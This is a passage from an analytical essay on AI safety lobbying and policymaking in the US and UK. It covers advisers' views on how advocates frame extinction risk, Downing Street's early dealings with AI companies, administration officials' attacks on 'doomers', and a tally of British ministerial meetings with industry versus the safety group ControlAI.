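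Collins advised technical experts to read political news and policy documents before talking to policymakers, and to avoid jargon and philosophical abstraction. He also suggested appealing to officials' existing interests. Someone worried about competition with China might dismiss a speech about humanity's future as techno-utopianism, but might like the idea that leading the world in AI safety would bring the country scientific prestige. Collins admitted that this means being willing to "cheapen yourself a little bit," and warned against taking it too far. His advice favors the cautious side of the argument about bluntness, but he was discussing how to get attention and gave no example of an official whose mind it had changed.

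Collins was bothered by a "totalising" attitude among some people who worry about existential risk. At its worst, he said, it implies that a small reduction in the risk matters so much that nobody need consider other values, such as openness and competition. He pointed out that many people in history have believed they were inventing the most important thing ever, and that the world would probably be much worse if everyone had given them free rein. He was explaining why these people clash with researchers who study bias and discrimination, not describing how they behaved in White House meetings. He also said they do "lots of excellent work."

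Ball, who comes from the other party, complained to 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that the Biden administration had put misinformation, bias, bioweapons and the end of the world into a single category called AI safety. He said most people in both parties could agree about bioweapons, but many Republicans objected to the rest, and opponents could attack the whole agenda by mocking the "doomer." He blamed the administration more than the people who lobbied it. Martin, whose view comes from cybersecurity rather than Republican politics, also thinks officials should deal with AI's dangers separately, because the remedies have little in common.

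This makes it harder to answer the legislators who complained that advocates ignore existing harms. Adding a few sentences about bias to a talk on extinction might please Representative Lieu, but it would repeat the mistake Ball describes. Ball suggests working on children's safety as a subject in its own right. To stop a chatbot from helping a teenager commit suicide, a company has to monitor conversations, set clear limits, make them hard to evade and decide when to alert someone. It needs much the same system to catch a person trying to make a bioweapon.

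In the interview highlights that Wiblin published, Ball also says that officials discussing risk among themselves assumed no measure would work completely and asked how much risk they could live with. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, but a determined customer could split an order into pieces too short to screen, so the government also relies on intelligence work and on watching for outbreaks. Someone who believes that the first uncontrolled superintelligence will kill everyone can't accept a series of "95% solutions," and has to explain to officials why their usual method won't work.

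Officials can agree with much of what AI safety lobbyists argue and still reject their proposals. Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%, but he thinks most proposals for regulating it are premature. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and supported a later bill, SB 53, after new AI models impressed him. He has since joined OpenAI, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so his employer has an interest in his more recent opinions.

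He also admits that he softened his own case. Before he joined the government, he defended open AI models mainly as good for innovation, because that made sense to his audience, but his real motive was a fear that a few companies would have too much power.

### Downing Street

James Phillips was a politically appointed special adviser in Downing Street. Phillips (2023), in *Mind games*, recalls that frequent conversations with researchers at AI companies made his team increasingly concerned. He says the researchers thought they were much closer to superintelligence than the public knew, and some were frightened of what they were making. Phillips wrote this in an article calling for outside audits and limits on computing power, so he was by then an advocate himself.

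The advocates' 2023 statement on extinction seems to have also reached Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that when Altman, Amodei and Hassabis visited in May 2023, Sunak surprised them by turning from economic opportunities to risks. According to two people with knowledge of the meeting, he wanted to know why they had signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety published it a few days after the visit, so either Sunak had heard about it early or the sources have combined two conversations.

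Sunak got the three executives to promise early access to their models, and a small team in Downing Street then had to work out what that meant. The team asked for the models' weights, which are the numbers that make up the neural network and are a company's most valuable secret. The companies refused. Officials soon found that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately conceded that asking for the weights had been a mistake. They also concluded that they needed to stay on good terms with the companies. Advocates who want a department to confront AI companies are therefore talking to officials who depend on those companies' cooperation.

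Matt Clifford, who helped organize the Bletchley summit for Sunak, gave a simpler explanation for the summit's focus on safety. He told a parliamentary committee that AI had reached an inflection point, according to evidence published by UK Parliament. That may be true, but a government representative is unlikely to tell a committee that lobbyists persuaded the prime minister to focus on safety.

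### Appointees against "doomers"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until early 2026, has made the most hostile public statements. In August 2025 he said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" (Fortune, 2025). That October, replying to a post by one of Anthropic's founders, he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture means shaping rules to favor one's own company. He also blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state laws that the White House was trying to stop.

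That November, Sacks charged that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had turned Americans against AI. His evidence, as reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), was that effective altruist donors had spent more than $1 billion on existential risk, and that 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 83% of people in China. But the $1 billion includes money for research, and opinion in the two countries could differ for many reasons. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, noted that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. If the spending had shaped public opinion, one would expect the public to share the donors' fears.

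Sacks took part in the fight over AI regulation, and these statements attack a company and its supporters rather than describe anyone who came to see him. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, calls the idea that AI safety is just a commercial tactic a "convenient line" for people who want faster development. In March 2026, Sacks himself said that Anthropic might be acting out of ideology rather than to keep out competitors, according to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026).

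Other appointees used similar language. Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in February 2025, and OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, complained that international talks on AI maintained an atmosphere of fear. But by May 2026 the administration was considering a formal government review of new models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes this change to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had also alarmed Congress. (The columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic.) The White House even opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to the model. Sacks's departure may also have contributed to the change. The article doesn't suggest that advocates had found a better way to make their case to these officials.

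### Meetings with British ministers

British ministers publish lists of their outside meetings, which allow a rough comparison of who gets to see them. lgonza and a co-author reviewed the lists from October 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 AI-related meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, held 314 of the industry's meetings and none of ControlAI's. Google and its AI lab DeepMind met that department's ministers 37 times, compared with 28 meetings for all non-industry groups combined.

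The reported ratio of industry to non-industry voices at the department is 8.7 to 1, although 314 to 28 would be about 11 to 1. The two may have been counted differently. Either way, the imbalance is large, and the true number of industry contacts is higher because the lists leave out informal conversations and meetings with special advisers.

The paper, whose authors have ties to ControlAI, acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like. ControlAI spent most of its time on backbench MPs and peers, while companies concentrated on ministers. The lists also don't record how many meetings each side requested. If ControlAI got one meeting from 50 requests, its message or reputation might be to blame, but one from two requests would mean very little. Ministers also have many reasons to see Google, such as jobs and investment, that have nothing to do with how well its lobbyists speak.

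Not all of the industry's meetings were arguments against safety rules. DeepMind's Hassabis had signed the statement on extinction risk from AI, and some of the meetings may have covered the same dangers that ControlAI wanted to discuss. ControlAI did brief the prime minister's office, but no official has published an account of the briefing.
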